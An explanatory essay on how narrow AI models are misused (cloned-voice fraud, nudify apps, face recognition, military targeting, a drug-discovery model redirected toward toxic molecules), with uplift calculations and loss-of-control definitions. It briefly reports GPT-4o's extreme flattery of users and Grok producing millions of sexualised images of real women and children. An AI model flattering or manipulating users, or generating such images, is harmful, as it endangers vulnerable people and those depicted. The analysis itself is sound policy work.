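# Misuse of narrow AI models, and whether combining specialised systems could produce general intelligence

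## What narrow, general and composed AI mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) models do a single job, such as cloning a voice or predicting the shape of a protein. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can write, translate, program and answer questions on most subjects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a system that could do the cognitive tasks that people can do.

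Three questions connect these ideas. The first is how much harm people can do with AI that has only one use. A fraudster with a recording of someone's speech can use software that only clones voices to imitate that person and phone their parents to ask for money. The second is whether many specialised systems, joined together, could amount to general intelligence or help to bring it about. Suppose a company has one program that reads invoices, another that translates, hundreds more like them, and a coordinator that sends each job to the right program. With enough programs, the combined system can do nearly any office task, although each program does only one. The third is how to weigh misuse that is already possible against dangers from an AGI that may be further off. A government with money for one programme might have to choose between protecting pensioners from cloned voices and paying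 for research on how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers.

### Narrow models, general-purpose models and AGI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines narrow AI as AI that specialises in one task or a few very similar ones. Its second edition (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives chess and the ranking of web search results as examples. Developers of a narrow model choose the task before training. *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of spotting faulty components on a production line. Developers of a general-purpose model train it on very large amounts of data with no particular task in mind, and the uses come afterwards.

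The *International AI Safety Report* defines a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if people can adapt it to do so. Adapting includes fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller dataset), writing careful instructions, and connecting the model to other software. A text-only model can qualify. The report excludes narrow AI because general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. It notes that narrow systems can also cause harm, from biased hiring to car crashes.

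General-purpose AI already exists. Whether AGI does depends heavily on the definition. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, meant AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised a looser definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI, because breadth is what counts.

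Later definitions have not converged. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues chose the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as their standard in 2025. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a stricter definition in its collection, which requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. AGI arrived in 2023 by the loosest of these standards but may be a long way off by the strictest. People who argue about whether a collection of specialised systems could "be AGI" therefore sometimes disagree only about what the term means.

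### Breadth and strength

A narrow AI system can perform its task well. Morris and colleagues propose rating systems on a grid, with separate scales for performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
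| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | online marketplaces that pass small tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
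| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but its overall rating was Emerging, and it did no better than that on mathematics and factual accuracy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is much narrower. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it can do little else.

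Morris and colleagues call the placements in their grid approximate, and they leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass (they guess a very high percentage, though probably not all). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to their framework, says that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The grid also has only two columns for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels of it. Their objection is fair, because many of the systems that matter for misuse are more general than a chess program but less general than a chatbot.

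### Hard cases

Image generators can be called narrow because they make only pictures, or general because those pictures have many uses, including as advertisements, technical drawings and forged evidence. Morris and colleagues classed DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, as narrow. They rated it no higher than Expert because it got fingers and lettering wrong, though it drew better than most people can. The *International AI Safety Report* lists image generators as general-purpose, and European law leans the same way. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the test in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. *Overview of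 Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that large models that only transcribe speech or forecast the weather do not qualify.

Protein models are also hard to classify. AlphaFold is a textbook narrow system on the grid, but the *International AI Safety Report* classifies its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because it can do many distinct tasks within structural biology. Clare and colleagues keep that classification, though their glossary describes models trained on biological or chemical data as "specialised". Both descriptions are fair, because AlphaFold 3 does many things within one field. Questions about misuse depend on the field, so it makes sense to call a model narrow if its developers built it for one task or one domain. By that definition, AlphaFold 3 is narrow, and so are biological AI models in general, which developers train mainly on biological data to predict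 or design proteins, genes or genomes.

A model used only for programming can still count as general-purpose. Clare and colleagues classify Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, this way, and the classification holds up well. The models inside such tools are language models, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of general purpose. A model that can write and run programs can also indirectly do anything a program can do. This ability was less useful while the results were unreliable. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, dates the change to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding tools dependable enough for daily work.

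A language model fine-tuned only for biology is the opposite case, a broadly trained model with a narrow use. The *International AI Safety Report* explicitly counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks. This seems right, since whoever adapted the model once can adapt it again, and a person who wants to misuse it is not bound by its developer's intended purpose. The EU also takes the original model into account. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. So of two models that answer the same biological questions, one can count as narrow and the other as general-purpose, depending on whether the developer started from biological data or from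 a large share of the internet.

### Systems, and systems made of systems

A chatbot that sends a protein sequence to AlphaFold and explains the answer in plain English is a system rather than a single model, so it fits none of these categories. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. Clare and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) provides a newer example, in which Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access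 and pass verification.

The distinction matters in practice because filters around a model work only while the developer runs it. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Clare and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that their use of it may go unmonitored.

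The *International AI Safety Report* classifies any system built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, so the chatbot with access to AlphaFold is general-purpose even though AlphaFold is not. Together, the chatbot and AlphaFold also form a composed system, which means several AI systems joined so that their outputs serve one task. The chatbot is the orchestrator, the component that splits up the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Composed systems can take other forms, from fixed pipelines to loose networks of agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, often using other software, with little human oversight.

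The grid does not rule out counting a composed system as AGI. Morris and colleagues insist that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a thousand cooperating specialists have the same standing as one large model. The grid also contains a loose precedent. In the general column, at the level "No AI", it lists Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that distributes small tasks to human workers and does not owe its generality to any single part of its software. But Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new skills. This requirement is harder for a collection of specialists to meet, because the collection covers only tasks for which somebody has already built a specialist.

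### Misuse, accident and loss of control

People often confuse misuse of AI with accidents and loss of control. Misuse, or malicious use, means using an AI system to cause harm. The voice-cloning fraud is misuse, and its software works as its makers designed it to. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a medical system recommends the wrong treatment or a driving system misjudges a junction. Loss of control, as Clare and colleagues define it, is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They discuss it under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability failures, but the remedies have little in common, because a developer can withdraw and repair a faulty medical system, while no one can withdraw a system that is outside anyone's control.

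The categories can overlap. Someone could set an agent to attack a company and then find that it will not stop. Still, the categories map usefully onto the grid. Morris and colleagues expect the risks of every narrow system, and of general systems below the Expert level, to come mostly from human misuse, which they define loosely to include accidental as well as malicious acts. They expect many of the worries about existential risk, such as human extinction, to arise with general systems at the Exceptional or Superhuman level.

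Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A company may run a very capable model as a tool that acts only on request, or let it work unsupervised. Assessing misuse requires a different measure of capability, called uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success over the best other means available.

### General-purpose models in December 2026

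The chatbots on the 2023 grid are a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do now. Anthropic reports that in testing before their release in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced working designs for three electronic devices, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, gives the model 65 points on its index of general ability, where the median for comparable models is 40. Models still differ in their strengths. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model slightly older than the current GPT-6.2, set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Real jobs also remain harder for models than tests. When the research group Epoch AI gave models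 its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick judges that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Matching most experts is a higher bar than Competent AGI on the grid, which requires only the level of the median skilled adult, although the grid covers a wider range of tasks than computer work. So there is a fair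 case that the best general-purpose models have reached Competent AGI, a level no system had reached three years ago.

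## Why an AI system need not be general to be dangerous

Many potential harms from AI don't depend on when AGI arrives, because they require only a system that is good at one thing. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a recent article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes this case. It points out that people who doubt that AGI is coming tend to dismiss catastrophic risks along with it. But a biologist with bad intentions would need only a model with strong abilities in biology, not AGI, to develop a new weapon. AI progress has also been uneven, with models superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. If that continues, Transformer expects the first dangers to whole societies to come from systems that excel in one dangerous area and are mediocre at everything else.

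The argument has four premises:

1. Some serious harms need AI that is competent in only one domain.
2. Narrow systems have that competence already, or soon will.
3. People or ordinary tools can supply all the other steps.
4. Somebody is willing to do it.

All four conditions have to be true of the same harm. Fraud with cloned voices easily meets them. Mass killing is much harder to judge, because few people want to commit it and the steps that AI does not help with may be very difficult.

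Transformer's examples don't all support the same conclusion. A model built for biology is narrow in the sense used here, but GPT-4o was a general-purpose OpenAI model. Transformer suggests that GPT-4o's extreme flattery of users may have played a part in several suicides. That case is evidence that AI can do serious harm before AGI exists, but it doesn't show that a narrow model can.

### Where the argument can fail

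A narrow AI system can be dangerous because people can supply the skills it lacks. A fraudster who uses AI to clone a voice, for example, can supply the phone number, the believable story and the bank account that the fraud also requires. The objection that serious harm always takes more than one skill is stronger when no person is involved to supply the others.

Loss of control is the clearest exception, and Transformer acknowledges that it depends on AGI. When someone misuses a narrow tool, that person makes the plan, gets round obstacles and reacts when others try to stop them. A system outside anyone's control would have to do all this itself. Commenters on *An example of deadly nongeneral AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated an imaginary system that could only plan medical programmes. One thought such a system would be easy to catch because it has no concept of lying and would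 describe even a lethal plan in full, so the operator would change the goal and try again. Others replied that a system with no model of human minds could hardly understand a request to explain itself, and that after enough attempts the operator might get a plan whose description happened to be misleading.

The worry about misleading descriptions is reasonable, but it concerns an accident in which a person approves a bad plan and carries it out. Simple programs can also escape their makers' control, as computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have done since the 1980s. But people have managed to contain them, partly because a worm doesn't adjust to what they do to stop it.

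Whether narrow systems are competent enough to be dangerous depends on the type of harm. They are plainly good enough at imitating voices. In one study described in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Most of the evidence on hacking comes from general-purpose AI. In one leading competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which placed it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. Criminals can buy ready-made AI hacking tools on underground markets. These tools may look narrow to the buyer, but any that contain a language model get their skill from broad training.

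The most serious doubt is whether someone could complete the remaining steps. A person with excellent instructions may still lack the materials, which governments can restrict, or the practical skill, which people mostly learn by working under someone who already has it. If the lack of either is the main obstacle, better information changes little. Judging how far this holds in biology and chemistry requires evidence on models built for those fields.

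AI can write persuasive propaganda at almost no cost, but when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and AI had lowered the cost of the writing.

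A lack of intent may also limit misuse. Very few people want to kill on a large scale, and fewer still have the patience and skill to prepare for it. This is a good reason to think that catastrophic misuse is rare, but many people are willing to commit fraud. Easy tools can also make people willing to do harm they would not otherwise have attempted. Schools have reported pupils using apps to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and probably few of those pupils would have spent weeks learning to edit photographs to do it.

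### Measuring uplift

Uplift puts a number on how much a tool contributes:

uplift = (chance of success with the tool) − (chance of success with the best alternative)

Evaluators can easily overstate a model's uplift by comparing the model with no help at all instead of with the other help available. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of completing a task unaided, 60% with a good library and 90% with an AI model. The model's uplift is 30 percentage points, not 80, because the novice could have used the library.

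Experiments on persuasion show how much it matters to compare AI with the human alternative. The *International AI Safety Report* collects several that measured how far people's views moved. In a study of trivia questions with 1,242 participants, talking to an AI system shifted beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 for talking to a person. In a study of policy issues with 25,982 participants, text written by AI moved opinion by 9 points, compared with 8 for text written by people. A third study used real covert propaganda as its human baseline, and the AI text did slightly worse, at 21.2 points against 23. The AI was persuasive in all three studies, but it clearly beat the human alternative only in the trivia study. These figures measure the size of the effect rather than the chance of success. They also leave out cost, and a propagandist who gets the same result without paying writers can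 afford to produce far more.

A tool can also give someone a large uplift on one step of a project and still leave the whole project likely to fail. Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must succeed, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at the other. Someone with a 10% chance at step A and a 1% chance at step B has a 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%, chance of completing the project. If a tool raises the chance at step A to 90% but does not help with step B, the overall chance rises ninefold to 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and the project still fails more than 99 times in 100. Even if the tool made success at step A certain, the overall chance would be only 1%.

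The result changes completely if step B is easier:

| Chance of success at step B | Overall chance without the tool | Overall chance with the tool | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

The tool and the ninefold ratio are the same in every row, so the ratio is a poor guide to danger. Most of the disagreement about catastrophic misuse is, in effect, about which row applies.

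Transformer describes a hypothetical expert rather than a beginner. An expert probably belongs near the bottom of the table, since the practical steps are familiar. But an expert may also be good at step A already, and someone who starts at 85% gains almost nothing from a tool that reaches 90%. A narrow tool most helps people who are good at every step except the one it performs.

The example also assumes only one attempt. If someone who has completed step A can try step B ten times, with a 1% chance each time, the chance of at least one success is about 9.6%, and the overall chance of success with the tool rises from 0.9% to 8.6%. So a step that looks prohibitive is less of a barrier to someone with time and money, unless each failure uses up scarce materials or attracts the police.

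### Sexual images made without consent

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The app has a narrow use, but to cause harm with it a user needs only a photograph and somewhere to send the result. Many of these tools are free or cheap, require no technical skill and allow anonymity, and the great majority of the apps explicitly target women, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had pictures of themselves turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected.

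General-purpose systems can do the same thing. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, according to The New York Times. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in that sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not assess whether the people shown had agreed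 to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore not count as abuse.

Counts of illegal images of children need more care. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and has it removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes that the new figure covers only still images. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* reports that the number of AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, but images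 and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). If the IWF counted the same way throughout, the number of stills must have fallen in 2025, from about 7,000. Part of the rise in 2026 would then be a return to an earlier level, although 6,310 in six months is still well above the pace of 2024.

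American figures vary even more with the method. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the hotline to which US technology companies report abuse. It received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024. For 2025, NCMEC at first gave a total of 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million had come from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives more than 400,000, divided as follows:

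| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone had used it | more than 200,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no written instructions | more than 145,000 |
| Users attempting to generate abuse images | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse images | more than 7,000 |
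| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

Fewer than one report in fifty is of the kind most readers would picture on hearing the total. The 12,000 reports about training data don't describe misuse of a model. Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them in had marked only about 11,000.

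NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child. In Britain, under-18s made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that the images in 268 of the 420 met the legal definition of abuse material. Both numbers may include pictures that someone edited without AI.

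Hardly anyone disputes that making these images is misuse, but people disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the companies. British law punishes those who adapt or distribute models designed to produce abuse material. The IWF wants binding rules for developers as well. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) quotes the IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, as saying that companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". The Grok case supports that position. In January 2026 Grok's developer, xAI, limited the image tools to paying users and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, so at least some of the abuse had been preventable.

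### Fraud with cloned voices

When scammers fake a call from a relative, the narrow model supplies only the voice. A person chooses the victim, invents the emergency and collects the money, perhaps with a chatbot's help on the script. Company executives have also authorised transfers of millions to impostors.

The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to count AI-related fraud separately. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, out of just over a million, and reported losses of $20.9 billion across all complaints. AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was around $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the money went on fake investments, which cost victims a lot with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI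 doubled the losses.

Cloned voices account for an unknown part of the $893 million in recorded losses from AI-related fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of it came from investment scams. That leaves about $261 million for all other types, including the "family in distress" calls that AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions in its summary of the figures. Recorded losses from those calls can't be much more than $261 million and may be far less. For comparison, IC3, the FBI unit that collects the complaints, lists $929 million in losses from romance and confidence scams.

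The real losses are certainly larger. The FBI said that its AI totals might be too low, and many victims of fraud never report it. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey that scams of all kinds cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission. Victims can also misjudge whether AI was used. Someone who panicked on a bad phone line may not know whether the voice was a clone or a stranger sobbing, and a mistake either way would distort the count.

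None of these figures measures uplift. Fraudsters were telephoning grandparents and pretending to be grandchildren long before software could copy a voice, and complaint data can't show how often the same fraudsters would have succeeded without voice cloning. The listening study gives a reason to expect a sizeable effect, since a voice that 80% of people accept removes the most obvious ground for suspicion. This use of voice cloning is clearly misuse, as nobody defends it as legitimate.

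### Face recognition and repression

Face recognition software compares a face on camera with stored photographs, or sorts faces into categories, but it can't decide whom to arrest. Police forces supply the cameras, watch lists and officers, so a government that already has these needs very little from the AI.

The best-documented case is China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Paul Mozur reported in *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019), for The New York Times, that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used software half a million times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in the region of Xinjiang. The app was part of a system that pooled personal data from many sources, including cameras with face recognition, and flagged people for investigation.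 The narrow model, face recognition, was one of many inputs, and officials had chosen the rules that made someone a suspect.

A count of half a million scans doesn't show how many people were harmed, because most people whom a camera checks never learn of it, and when police do detain someone, the face match may be one of several reasons. Martin Beraja and colleagues measured a political effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by combining records of Chinese government purchases with data on protests. They found that local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This comes closer to measuring uplift than any count of scans, because it compares places that had more of the technology with places that had less.

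Chinese authorities reject the word "repression" and describe the measures in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism. The surveillance software also worked as its buyers intended, so nobody misused it by that standard. Its use still counts as misuse if misuse is defined as using AI to cause harm, because it harmed the people being watched. Safeguards against users who break the rules would not have prevented this, because the authorities using the software also write the rules.

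### Choosing military targets

Military targeting software is built to help people use force, so its contribution to deaths does not by itself show misuse. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), in +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a narrow program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, the program had marked up to 37,000 people, the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

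America's Maven began in 2017 as a narrow project to find objects in drone footage. It has since become a composed system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines many kinds of intelligence. It reportedly also ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

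AI's role in Minab is unclear. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

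If nobody meant to hit a school, the deaths in Minab count as accidents rather than misuse. People who consider the war unlawful may call the whole campaign misuse, and others may call it reckless to approve targets faster than anyone can check them. The two reported numbers can't settle this, because a thousand targets in a day measures only speed, and the death toll doesn't show how many would have died if people had worked through the same stale intelligence more slowly. Speed could still plausibly lead to harm, because it leaves less time to notice that a building on the list is now a school.

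### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Image abuse and voice fraud satisfy all four premises, mainly because the steps left to people are easy. They sit near the bottom of the table of two-step projects. Each incident can devastate a person or a family, but none threatens a whole society. The catastrophes that Transformer warns about could, but the difficulty of their remaining steps is still in dispute.

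The same uplift has different consequences for fraud and for catastrophic attacks. Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.9%. If fraudsters make a million attempts a year, their successes rise from about 1,000 to about 9,000, and the change soon appears in police statistics. If one group attempts a catastrophic attack once, it will most likely fail with or without the tool. But if a hundred groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to about 60%. A small uplift can therefore matter a great deal if enough people are willing to try, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many would attempt a catastrophic attack.

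The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the probability of ten years without one would be about 90%. If the yearly chance were 5%, that probability would still be about 60%. A year of fraud complaints is far more informative about the risk of fraud, even though the counts are flawed.

Frequent harms also give people a chance to correct mistakes. xAI restricted Grok's image tools within weeks of the first complaints, and Britain passed a law against models made for abuse after they had appeared. These measures came too late for the people in the pictures, but they can protect others. A catastrophe may leave no chance to correct mistakes, which is a reason to take precautions before one happens.

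How much precaution is justified depends on numbers no one has. An event with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people would kill 10,000 people a year on average. If the chance were one in 100,000, the average would be 100. Experts could disagree by that much about a particular attack without either side making an obvious mistake, and whether the rare harm or the frequent one deserved more attention would depend on which estimate was right.

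## Models built for chemistry and biology

Chemists use narrow models to search for new medicines. Biologists use them to predict the shapes of proteins and the effects of mutations, and to design new proteins. Much of this work depends on predicting harm. A drug company needs to know which molecules are poisonous to rule them out, and a vaccine designer needs to know how a virus might change. The same predictions could help someone who wants to hurt people, which is why researchers call these models dual-use. How much they would help depends on the steps that come after the prediction, and there is less evidence about those steps than about fraud or fake images.

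### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known case began when the organisers of a Swiss arms-control meeting asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to talk about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

Their software proposes molecules that might work as medicines, and it normally gives lower scores to those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers had it favour toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for finding cancer drugs, puts the time at under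 six hours. The list included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence as a warning, and left out the operational details.

They called the experience a "wake-up call" for their field. They wanted scientists to discuss misuse at major conferences and funders to ask applicants about it, but they did not ask anyone to stop using AI to find drugs. They also suggested that developers offer their models through an online interface, and share code and data only on request, to keep some control over how people use them. Other proposals were a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and better ethical training for science students, especially in computing.

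Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was less alarmed when interviewed for *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024). She accepted that such tools might make it easier for an extremely motivated group, such as a sophisticated state programme, to design toxic compounds. But the group would still need the expertise and materials to make the chemical, handle it safely and turn it into a weapon. This is difficult with known chemicals and harder with new ones, because nobody has studied how the new ones behave. Kosal also wanted more attention to motive, and asked why a state would choose this kind of weapon over a nuclear or conventional one.

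Urbina and colleagues showed that a person can easily turn a helpful model towards a harmful goal. That is compatible with Kosal's point that a design is far from a weapon. It is easy to read too much into the 40,000 figure, since it counts predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* also notes that the experiment showed how easy the redirection was, but not how toxic the molecules were, because nobody tested them. Some may be harmless or impossible to make.

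The uplift is also doubtful, because people who want a poison already have many to choose from, and a new molecule that nobody has made may be a worse choice than a known one. So the case is good evidence that narrow models can do dangerous work, but we can learn little from it about whether people can carry out the remaining steps.

### Wider access and worse worst cases

AI could make biological attacks more dangerous by letting more people carry them out, or by making the worst possible attack worse. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, links each effect to a different kind of model. Language models mainly widen access to harms that some experts could already cause, because they explain, plan and help with laboratory problems. Biological design tools, which are AI models that help to design proteins or other biological agents, mainly increase the harm that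 the worst attack could do.

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without biological design tools | A small number of people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the same harm |
| With biological design tools | A small number of people can cause worse harm | More people can cause worse harm |

Biological models differ from language models partly because of their training data. A language model learns from text that people have written, so most of what it can explain about biology is already known. A biological model learns from sequences and structures, and it can propose a protein that has never existed.

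Who can use the output also matters. A chatbot answers in plain English, but a design tool returns a sequence or a structure, which is useless to someone who can't physically make it. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that novices are unlikely to obtain such a design, because the tools require both scientific knowledge and programming skill. The tools therefore help people who were already capable the most.

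Sandbrink expects some of these people to work for governments. The United States left biological weapons out of its war plans in the 1960s, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. If AI made such weapons more predictable, governments might find them more attractive. Sandbrink considers terrorism with an AI-designed agent unlikely, since very few people want to attempt it and the design alone would take considerable skill, time and money.

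An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to consider access and worst-case harm separately. Suppose 1,000 people could each cause an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The expected toll is 1,000 × 0.00001 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year.

- If ten times as many people gain the ability, the expected toll rises to 1,000 a year, and the yearly chance of an outbreak rises from about 1% to about 10%.
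- If the outbreak becomes ten times as deadly, the expected toll also rises to 1,000, but the yearly chance of an outbreak stays at about 1%.
- If both happen, the expected toll rises to 10,000.

Checks on customers and users are most effective at keeping the number of capable people from growing. They are less effective against a small number of skilled people in a government laboratory, who would probably pass any such check.

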